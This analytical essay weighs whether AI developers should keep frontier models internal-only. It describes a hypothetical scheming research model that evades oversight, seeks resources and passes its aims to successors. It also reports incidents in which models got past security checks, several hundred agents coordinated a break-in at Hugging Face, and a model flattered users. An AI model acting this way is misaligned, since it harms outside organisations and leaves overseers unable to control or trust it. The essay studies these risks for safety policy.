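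A company that has never sold anything is less able to keep its best model unreleased. Investors are evidently willing to fund a developer with no product. Nvidia committed $5 billion to Safe Superintelligence, much of it to buy Nvidia's own equipment, according to Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign*. But the $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence had reportedly raised by August is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in six months.

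Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November. They can't easily force it to release a model, because the seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to Business Standard. Unhappy shareholders can still sell, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the value of its employees' shares. Even so, Anthropic announced its pause in releases only eleven days after the listing.

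Customers are a more immediate constraint. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Zvi attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to its models falling behind rivals' in practical quality. But revenue grew by 47% over the previous quarter, so a few months of weaker models did limited damage in a fast-growing market.

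Several employees at the companies also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety and favour releasing models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which summarises the Axios investigation.

None of this requires a company to sell its best model, though. Customers care about usefulness as well as ability. In *AI #197*, published in December, Zvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5 because he found Astra less useful in many ways. He is only one user, but a company with many customers like him could keep a more capable model internal and lose little business.

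### Would several rivals all hold back?

In the comments under an essay by the research organisation Forethought on merging AI projects into one, one of the essay's writers doubted that five similarly advanced projects would all refrain from selling. The writer argued that any of them could sell at a good price while the others held back, and that all of them would eventually need revenue because they couldn't rely on investment for ever. The writer admitted to not being an economist and invited objections.

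The writer thought a developer with a big lead would behave differently. It might well want to charge monopoly prices, as another commenter had argued, but it could charge them for weaker models. It could then keep its most advanced models to itself and use them to extend its lead.

The argument about five equal projects is a convincing reason to expect them to sell something, but a weaker reason to expect them to sell their best models. Each company needs a public model good enough to keep its customers, and if all five have something better in reserve, none of them has to release it first. That can last until one company thinks it can win customers by releasing its better model first. The others then have to respond or lose business. Competition can therefore limit the gap between each company's public and internal models without closing it completely.

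### When internal-only use is likely to last

A company is most likely to keep its best model internal when it has a large lead and its older models still sell well. It loses few customers by waiting, and it can put any extra computing power into research that may extend its lead. Having plenty of cash makes this easier, as would a rule or agreement that stopped rivals from releasing their best models, since customers would have nowhere better to go. A sole frontier developer could meet most of these conditions for years.

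Keeping the best model internal is much harder to sustain when several companies are within a few months of each other, customers can switch quickly and large computing bills are coming due. Companies in that situation have good reason to delay releases or sell weaker versions, but any one of them would take a risk by never releasing its best model. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to this situation in late 2026, unless one of them has a much larger lead than outsiders can see.

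Outsiders could also learn about a company's motives from how it reacts to a rival's launch. If the company kept a stronger model internal for many months while the rival took its customers, and didn't cite safety or a shortage of computing power as the reason, it would probably have decided that research was worth more than sales.

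## Is a model safer when only its developer uses it?

Keeping a model internal stops customers from misusing it and makes it hard for rivals to copy. It helps much less against theft. It does nothing to stop the company's own staff from misusing the model, or the model from going wrong while it works for them. A company that releases a model normally keeps using it internally too, so the choice is between internal use alone and both internal and customer use.

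The table compares each danger with its level under a general release.

| Danger | Limited release | Internal-only use |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Much lower | None |
| Distillation by rivals | Lower | Very low |
| Theft of the weights | About the same | Perhaps less likely, but more harmful |
| Insider misuse | About the same | About the same, but harder to notice |
| Loss of control | Fewer routes outside the company | No routes through customers, but every internal route remains |

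The research organisation METR published an early statement of the problem, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, in January 2025. AI companies' safety policies at the time concentrated on testing a model before its public release. METR pointed out that this suits products such as cars and toys, where the buyer runs most of the risk. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, even while only its developer has it. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone has a product to sell. It still considered testing before release necessary, because that can prevent a lot of harm by customers.

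### Misuse and copying

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it. Once a model is on sale, a determined user may get past its refusals and filters by trying many different prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking.

Anthropic tested whether its models could turn 50 known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript into working attacks, giving each model five attempts per flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of its 250 attempts, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) notes that every attempt started from a crash someone had already found, that the test left out several of the browser's normal defences, and that nobody outside Anthropic had repeated it. Even with these important limits, the increase from two successes to 181 is a good reason not to sell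 a model to everyone at once.

Withholding a model protects against misuse of its capabilities only until another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but expected many companies to have similar models soon, and in May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse.

Rivals need many of a model's answers to distil it, so they can't easily distil an internal-only model. They can still learn something from what the company publishes, such as hundreds of mathematical proofs, or from a product that runs on the hidden model. Preventing distillation mainly protects the company's lead, but it also helps safety somewhat, because a rival's copy may lack the original's refusals and filters.

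### What defenders gained from Mythos Preview

The best evidence for withholding a model comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. About 50 partners had the model from April, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that roughly 150 more organisations would join in June. The partners used it to look for vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could exploit).

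According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

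In October Anthropic published much larger totals. Its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, had found another 5,500 by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that more than 33,000 of them were of high or critical severity. The partners' figures came from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic thought the true total could be at least five times higher.

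Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and repairs went much more slowly:

| Findings | Number found | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, in Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic's scans, to October | About 135,000 | More than 9,300 patches |
| Anthropic's public count for open-source software, to November | 37,966, most of them unchecked | 217 |

If each patch fixed one flaw, the organisations in the October figures had fixed about 7% of the flaws they had found. A large company can at least fix its own code, but open-source software often depends on volunteers, who have to read each report, decide whether it is right and write a fix.

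*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public records of the open-source findings by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of the 37,966 findings individually. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, which left 5,276. The people who maintain the affected software had received but not fixed 4,866 of them, and had not yet received another 193. The remaining 217 had been fixed, only 15 of them since Garrity's previous count in September.

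Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. Anthropic's Mythos Preview also tended to rate its findings as too severe. Help Net Security looked at 27 findings that had entered the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The model had labelled eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by maintainers.

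The benefit remains despite these problems. Anthropic warned in May that its count would miss some repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In October it said it had too few people to check more than about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. Mozilla's results are the strongest evidence of a real gain, since its developers had good reason to reject false reports and they repaired what they found.

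There is also some support from outside Anthropic. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. The timing fits Glasswing, but other AI tools were also improving. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced only 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, about 0.5% of all CVEs published that year. Its count may miss flaws that partners published under their own names.

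The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Anthropic's Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and he criticised the company for withholding details. If he is right, defenders could have done much of this work with models already on sale. Mozilla's comparison with Opus 4.6 is evidence against this, although Mozilla examined different versions of Firefox and may have put more effort into the second search. How well a model can turn flaws into attacks also matters, and the Firefox test of this ability found a very large gap between the two Claude models.

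Nobody has published the most useful number, which is how many flaws defenders fixed before attackers had a similar model. Some of the findings from April to July probably came after the defenders' head start ended, because Anthropic released successor models in June. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic. That might mean the programme worked, or that attackers had little interest in those flaws.

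Glasswing is also evidence for limited release rather than internal-only use. Partners found about 96% of the verified vulnerabilities in the October figures, many of them presumably in private code that Anthropic could not have searched. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely internal, it would have denied the model to attackers just as well but lost most of the defensive benefit.

### Theft of the weights

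A company can end the risks from customers' use of a model by taking it off the market, and the risks from internal use by telling its staff to stop using it. But the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR therefore described training a model as much harder to reverse than releasing it, and urged companies to secure their existing weights before developing more powerful models.

Internal-only use may make theft of a model's weights somewhat less likely. The developer doesn't have to store the weights on the computers of cloud companies that serve the model to customers, so fewer people have access to them. METR also accepted that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection, since thieves may not know there is anything worth stealing.

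However, the theft of an internal-only model would do more harm than the theft of one already on sale. Either way, the thief gets a version without the developer's filters, but an internal-only model also gives them an ability that nobody else outside the company has and that defenders have had no chance to prepare for. Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model addresses this danger more directly than its pause in releases does, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet.

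Glasswing has created a related target for theft, because Anthropic holds details of thousands of unpatched flaws. A thief who obtained them could start attacking without running the model.

### Misuse by insiders

METR's second concern was that employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. Tests before a public release come too late to prevent this if staff have been using the model for months.

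An insider may find misuse easier than a customer would. Some employees may be able to change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each request. Stix and colleagues note that an employee with this access could instruct a model always to act in that employee's interest. They mention a related case at Elon Musk's company xAI. For a time, the system prompt of the Grok 3 model reportedly told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm this. Grok 3 was a public product, so many people had a chance to notice its odd answers, but far fewer people would see the answers of a model used only internally.

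Companies can limit access to a few teams or leaders. This reduces the number of potential wrongdoers, but also the number of colleagues who might notice and report wrongdoing. The fear that insiders could seize power comes from the extreme case, in which only a handful of executives would have access to the model.

Releasing a model wouldn't remove any insider's access, but it would give outsiders a similar tool, which might help them detect or resist an insider's misuse. This helps only if the public version is nearly as capable as the internal one, but developers usually remove the most dangerous abilities before release.

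### How a misaligned model could affect its successors

Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which internal use leads to loss of control. The scenario assumes that the company has no effective rules for internal use.

A model used only by its developer can still be misaligned, and this can happen in ordinary ways. The developer may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. The model may also behave well in training but differently in new conditions, or learn to behave well only because that pleases the people who rate it. The developer might not notice these problems before it starts using the model.

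Suppose the company then tells the model to improve AI research. The results are excellent at first, and in the scenario the model makes training three times cheaper. The company gives it harder projects, more computing power and more freedom. Eventually the model runs into obstacles, such as an ethics review, a legal question or staff who want to change its goal. Its training has taught it to finish the job, so it looks for a way round them. When that works, it looks like a success, and further training rewards whatever led to it.

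After many rounds of this, the model might seek resources and avoid oversight whatever its task is. Extra computing power is useful for almost any long project, and a model can't finish its task if people switch it off, so it could behave this way without malice. The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims is called instrumental convergence. If the model also conceals what it is doing, it is scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals".

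This matters for later models because an AI that does research helps to make them. It may write the code that trains its successor, generate some of the training data and test the result. A scheming model could use this work to pass on its own aims, or do poor safety research so that nobody discovers them. The successor, which is more capable and probably more trusted, then takes over the research. By the end of the scenario, so many copies are doing so many jobs across the company that people who discover the problem may be unable to regain control.

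A fault can also spread without scheming. For example, a model might habitually claim that its code works when it hasn't checked. If the company asks it to grade practice answers from its successor, it could give high marks to answers that confidently claim success, and the successor would learn the same habit. If the older model also wrote the successor's tests, they may well miss it.

People could break this chain by grading a sample of answers themselves or by using an unrelated model for the tests, but both take time. Stix and colleagues expect companies to want to replace each research model as soon as a better one exists, which would leave less time for checks just as the models became harder to understand.

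The most uncertain part of the full scenario is whether models will develop hidden, lasting aims. In 2025 Stix and colleagues could cite only incompetent scheming in controlled experiments, and instrumental convergence is still a hypothesis. Ordinary faults could spread under much weaker assumptions, since companies already use models to generate training data and write production code.

Keeping a model internal closes off some routes to disaster, because a misaligned model without customers can't act inside thousands of other companies' computer systems. But a misaligned model could still cause disaster through AI research. That research happens inside the developer, so withholding the model from customers doesn't directly affect this risk.

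### OpenAI's paused internal deployment

Three sets of incidents in 2026 began before release or in testing. OpenAI disclosed one on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It involved an unreleased general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had earlier disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

OpenAI had given the model to a limited group of staff and was monitoring its use. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal test, staff asked it to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on the company's messaging system. The instructions for a public contest on the same task called for results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model got past the restrictions on its outside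 access to follow the contest instructions instead.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record-breaking entries used its method, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time. The harm was trivial because the leak was a useful idea about training, but dangerous content would have been just as impossible to take back.

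In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, it found a way past the check. It stated openly what it was doing in its comments to the user and its reasoning notes. This is bad behaviour, but it isn't scheming in Stix and colleagues' sense.

OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. The company then replayed a small set of the earlier situations and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that those they missed were of low severity. It restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

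OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual deployment, and to some extent it was. If it had released the model straight to millions of customers, the same failures would have occurred in many more places, with fewer people watching. Limited, closely monitored internal use is therefore a sensible safety measure. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker, because OpenAI chose the cases, judged their severity and didn't publish the detection rates.

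### The Hugging Face attack

In a far more serious incident, from 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It published its reassuring account of the long-running model the same day.

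METR published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

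This motive resembles the middle stage of Stix and colleagues' scenario, where a model trained to succeed treats a boundary as one more obstacle. METR reported no evidence that the agents wanted to control OpenAI or influence their successors. The incident is still alarming because hundreds of agents cooperated on something OpenAI hadn't asked for, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own test.

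OpenAI responded by isolating untrusted code more strictly, tightening network restrictions and reducing its systems' default permissions. It also expanded its monitoring and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The strictest controls applied to work on Astra and other cyber-related jobs. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

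OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Keeping the models off the market did not protect Hugging Face, which was not a customer and had no say in the test.

### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up incorrectly. Some of the break-ins happened as early as April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes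 for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

The company stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

Anthropic at first mostly blamed the faulty set-up. In a letter to Congress it wrote that the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals", a position it later walked back, according to a critic whom Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The set-up and the model's goals could both be at fault. A mistake in the set-up can give a model access to a real organisation's computers, but a well-aligned model would ideally notice that its target was real and stop.

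Opus 4.7 was available to Anthropic's customers by May, so the same model could be on general release and also break into an organisation during a test. Withholding it from customers would have made no difference to that test, but better control over what the test could reach would have.

All three sets of incidents support METR's view that models can cause harm before or apart from their release. They are weaker evidence for the full loss-of-control scenario, since the known motives were narrow and at least one model was open about its actions. But companies can report only the incidents they discover. Mills's sources also say the newest models hide their reasoning, and if that is true, a lack of detected scheming is less reassuring.

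### Is a model too dangerous to release also too dangerous for research?

Patel argues that a model is not safer when only its developer uses it. In his view, the problems a company must solve before it releases a model are a subset of those it must solve before it trusts the model to build its successor. He compares a company that withholds an unsafe model but uses it for AI research to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.

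The argument works well for honesty. Customers need a model that doesn't lie about what it has done, and researchers need this even more, because an undetected lie could affect every later model. A developer that can't make a model honest enough to sell has no good reason to believe the model's reports about its own experiments.

The argument also applies to most kinds of monitoring. Patel points out that a monitor that can't catch a model helping someone with a bioweapon is unlikely to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. The two jobs differ somewhat. A filter for customers can often judge a single request by its subject, but the trouble with OpenAI's long-running model became clear only over a series of actions. This makes research harder to monitor, as Patel would expect, but it also means a company could fail at one job and still make progress on the other.

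Patel's claim is weaker for resistance to hostile users. A public model has to withstand a huge number of strangers, some of whom will try every prompt they can think of. An internal model might serve a few hundred employees, and the company knows who they are and records their requests. A small, trusted research team might quite safely use a model that is honest and follows instructions carefully but is vulnerable to clever jailbreaks, even though selling it to the public could be reckless.

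Patel's own proposal contains another exception, because he suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign rivals can't use them to speed up their own work. A developer would have to build that refusal before release, but the refusal would make the model useless for building a successor.

Internal models can also be attacked. A dishonest employee could try the same jailbreaks as a customer, and an outsider could steal an employee's password. An agent that reads web pages or outside code may also come across instructions that someone has planted there. The company faces far fewer such attempts than it would after a public release, but one that succeeds could reach its most sensitive systems.

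Patel's argument therefore depends on why a company is holding a model back. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked safeguards against misuse by customers, and the company has now paused releases until it has better filters against such misuse. Using these models internally can be consistent with that concern. Internal use is much harder to defend when the company can't control the model or believe what it reports, because such a model is as unsuitable for unsupervised research as it is for sale. Mills's sources describe some of the newest models this way, and OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it frequently ignored instructions.

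Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Patel wants companies to release a model before they use it to build the next one. Anthropic's statement is also compatible with the opposite response, restricting a model's internal use until it is safe enough for that work, whether or not the company ever sells it.

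## What can outsiders no longer check when the best model is not released?

Patel and Anthropic agree that a company shouldn't trust an unsafe model with sensitive research. If the model is used only internally, the company's own staff decide whether it is safe enough, and outsiders have very little they can use to check that judgment.

### What a general release does for accountability

After a general release, many people use the model in ways its developer never tried. Researchers can run their own tests and compare the model with others, and rivals have a commercial reason to look for its weaknesses. Journalists and legislators can see what AI can now do. Patel values release partly because he thinks it would make the public and governments pay attention. Faults also cost the developer money, since customers can complain publicly or leave.

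Kwon and Casper observe that companies often make real improvements once a problem becomes visible. Internal use doesn't expose problems to outsiders, who learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Governments can oversee a technology even when it stays on its owner's premises. Kwon and Casper point out that government inspectors work inside American nuclear facilities with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must give the regulator detailed trial plans before testing begins.

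| What outsiders can do | General release | Limited release | Internal-only use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model in unplanned ways | Anyone can | Chosen partners can, often for one kind of work | Nobody can |
| Compare it with rival models | Anyone can | Partners can, if the company lets them publish | Outsiders have only the company's own scores |
| See what it can do | At first hand | Through partners' results | Through results the company publishes |
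| Make faults costly | Through lost customers and bad publicity | Partly, since partners can complain or leave | Rarely, unless a fault harms an outsider or leaks |

Project Glasswing preserved some of this scrutiny. The maintainer of curl could say publicly that many of the flaws reported to him weren't real, and VulnCheck could count the repairs. But they judged only the model's findings, and most outsiders couldn't run the model to see how it behaved in other work. Anthropic also chose the partners, who joined to find software flaws and had no particular reason to test whether the model would do honest AI research.

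Even when a model is generally released, the public can't test the helpful-only versions that staff may use. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems tend to change continuously because no customer needs a stable version. An outside test could therefore go out of date quickly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's tests all missed a fault in one of its models that became obvious within days of release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

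A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong. The company had begun to base part of the model's reward on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this probably weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it.

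*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users then complained that the model had become overly flattering. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, but wrote that its "evals won't catch everything."

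The case is good evidence that public use reveals faults that tests miss. But OpenAI's own experts had noticed a problem and the company overruled them, so better internal decisions might also have prevented it. The small trial with outside users made matters worse because their approval helped persuade OpenAI to go ahead, and a limited release could easily repeat that mistake.

Flattery is also easy to notice in an ordinary conversation, while users would find it much harder to detect a model that deliberately hid its aims. Still, if OpenAI had kept a sycophantic model for its own research, it might have praised weak ideas for months before anyone worked out why the results were disappointing.

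### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, made a broader case for outside scrutiny in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument about secret internal use applies however many developers there are.

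Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a new frontier ability three to nine months after achieving it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer while the system automated their research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

If the best model were kept internal, only a few dozen people would be responsible for aligning it and checking whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. For example, staff might propose a redesign that would probably let people monitor the model's thoughts, but would take a lot of time and money and make the model much less capable. Leaders who would rather not believe they had taken a huge risk might find it easy to refuse.

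People can find and fix many alignment failures, but some failures make an AI stop people from noticing or correcting them. Kokotajlo argues that even one of these could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than people and has wide permissions. He therefore thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. His rough percentages for different kinds of misalignment aren't much help, because they don't match his own list and add up to only 95%.

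Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose their internal models' abilities, publish their safety arguments and give outside scientists monitored access. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and checking those arguments. The same few leaders would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a wider range of people first.

Outsiders would try different methods, and their pay and reputations wouldn't depend on the project going ahead. Adding reviewers wouldn't guarantee a better answer, since a model that can fool a few dozen specialists might fool ten thousand. But these differences are still a strong reason to widen access, even for readers who find Kokotajlo's forecast too pessimistic.

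The companies were less secretive in 2026 than his scenario suggests, although he was writing about AGI, not models like Model 2. Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 existed, and both companies publicised what their unreleased models could prove. Evidence about alignment remained much harder to get. If Anthropic omitted some tests of Model 2, as Xataka reported, nobody outside the company could run them instead.

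### Would disclosure help rivals and spies?

Disclosure could make a race worse. If a company announces that it has a much better model, rivals may hurry to catch up and cut corners on safety, and foreign spies may learn where to look. Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because of its effect on rivals, but he changed his mind when he came to expect them to race about as hard as they could anyway.

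Kokotajlo also expects China's government to find out what is happening, regardless of what the American public knows. His example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Officials hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo does not want companies to publish their models' weights, but he thinks they can reveal a model's abilities and their reasons for considering it safe without giving terrorists the model itself.

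One commenter on the essay objected that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal test scores, access to the models and employees' descriptions of their work could show rivals which research to pursue, and help them attract investment and distil the models. The commenter thought the disagreement might come down to how much this would help rivals.

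Another participant replied that we should compare worlds with and without a rule that applies to every company. Secrecy is worth defending on safety grounds only if companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. Investors and people in the industry also tend to know roughly what is going on already, while the public can dismiss unofficial reports as hype. The first reader was sympathetic but worried that disclosure might help the most reckless companies catch up with more careful ones.

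Kokotajlo's reply is more convincing about foreign governments with good spies than about American competitors. How much competitors would gain from disclosure also depends on the developer's lead. Developers at about the same level would learn fairly little from each other's scores, but a sole frontier developer could give away a lot by showing that a particular approach works. The kind of disclosure matters too, because rivals can distil a model they can query but not a written safety argument.

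### Why outsiders can check a proof without the model

Some claims about unreleased models are easy to check from outside. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

A successful check in Lean shows only that the code proves a particular statement, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. People still have to confirm that the statement is the real problem. The article reported that nobody outside the team had yet done so, but the specialists who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, settled the question on 21 November.

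*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof without requiring specialists to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Mathlib already contained a version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate programs checked the proof. The checks used an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

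They also did not need to know which model had helped him. The announcement didn't name the version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, but Mills reported that it was unreleased.

The proof is therefore correct as far as anyone can tell, but people don't yet understand it well. Alpöge admitted that he hadn't mastered the parts Claude worked out. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on the day of the announcement. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

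OpenAI's results are at different stages:

| Result from an unreleased OpenAI model | What outsiders have confirmed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, announced on 8 September | Mathematicians believe the proof is correct | The written paper and the Lean code don't match |
| Yang–Mills problem, on the equations behind particle physics, announced on 26 October | Five physicists accepted the first half of the problem on 10 November | OpenAI's model hasn't solved the second half, and the written proof is still secret |

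OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and Lean code. Mathematicians told NPR they had learned very little from the 166-page paper, which one called "not written for humans". On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the code contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. His team could find the mismatch because OpenAI had published both the paper and the code.

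OpenAI gave outsiders less to check with Yang–Mills. The five physicists OpenAI had chosen published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said they didn't claim to understand that proof fully. Other specialists can check the code, but without the written proof they can't look for the kind of mismatch Hansen's team found.

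Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a separate Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. Two days later, it had no outside confirmation, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

### Why outsiders can't check alignment

Outsiders can't tell from a correct proof how a model produced it. Before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting drafts of their work on fluid equations into OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on those drafts and said he got no answer.

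OpenAI denied that any person or AI agent on the project had looked at user data. It acknowledged that it can use data with identifying details removed to improve its models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem*. Mathematicians can't tell from the proof whether user data contributed to it, so someone would have to inspect OpenAI's training records.

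A claim that a model is well aligned is even harder to check. A finished proof is correct or incorrect whoever wrote it, but alignment concerns what a model will do in the future, including in situations nobody has tried. A company can publish its test results, but outsiders can't repeat the tests on a model they don't have. They also can't tell whether the company left out unfavourable results or whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test.

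If a company releases its best model, outsiders can disprove a claim that the model is aligned by finding cases where it lies or ignores its instructions. They can't prove the claim by testing, because nobody can try every situation. If the model stays internal, only the company can look for those cases, and it has commercial reasons to hope there aren't any.

### What remains if a company never releases the model

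Outsiders would still have a few sources of information about an internal-only model. The examples from 2026 give a rough idea of how late that information arrives.

| Source | Who controls the information | Delay in a 2026 example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | The company | Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August, probably a month or more after staff began using it |
| Employees who speak out | The employees, within the limits of what they know | Mills published their fears in November, perhaps five months after attitudes began to change |
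| Leaks | Whoever obtains and passes on the material | A draft about Mythos Preview leaked in March, roughly a month after internal use began |
| Official inquiries | The company holds the records, and officials decide what to ask for | After Mills's article, a congressman called for the public to hear from the employees |

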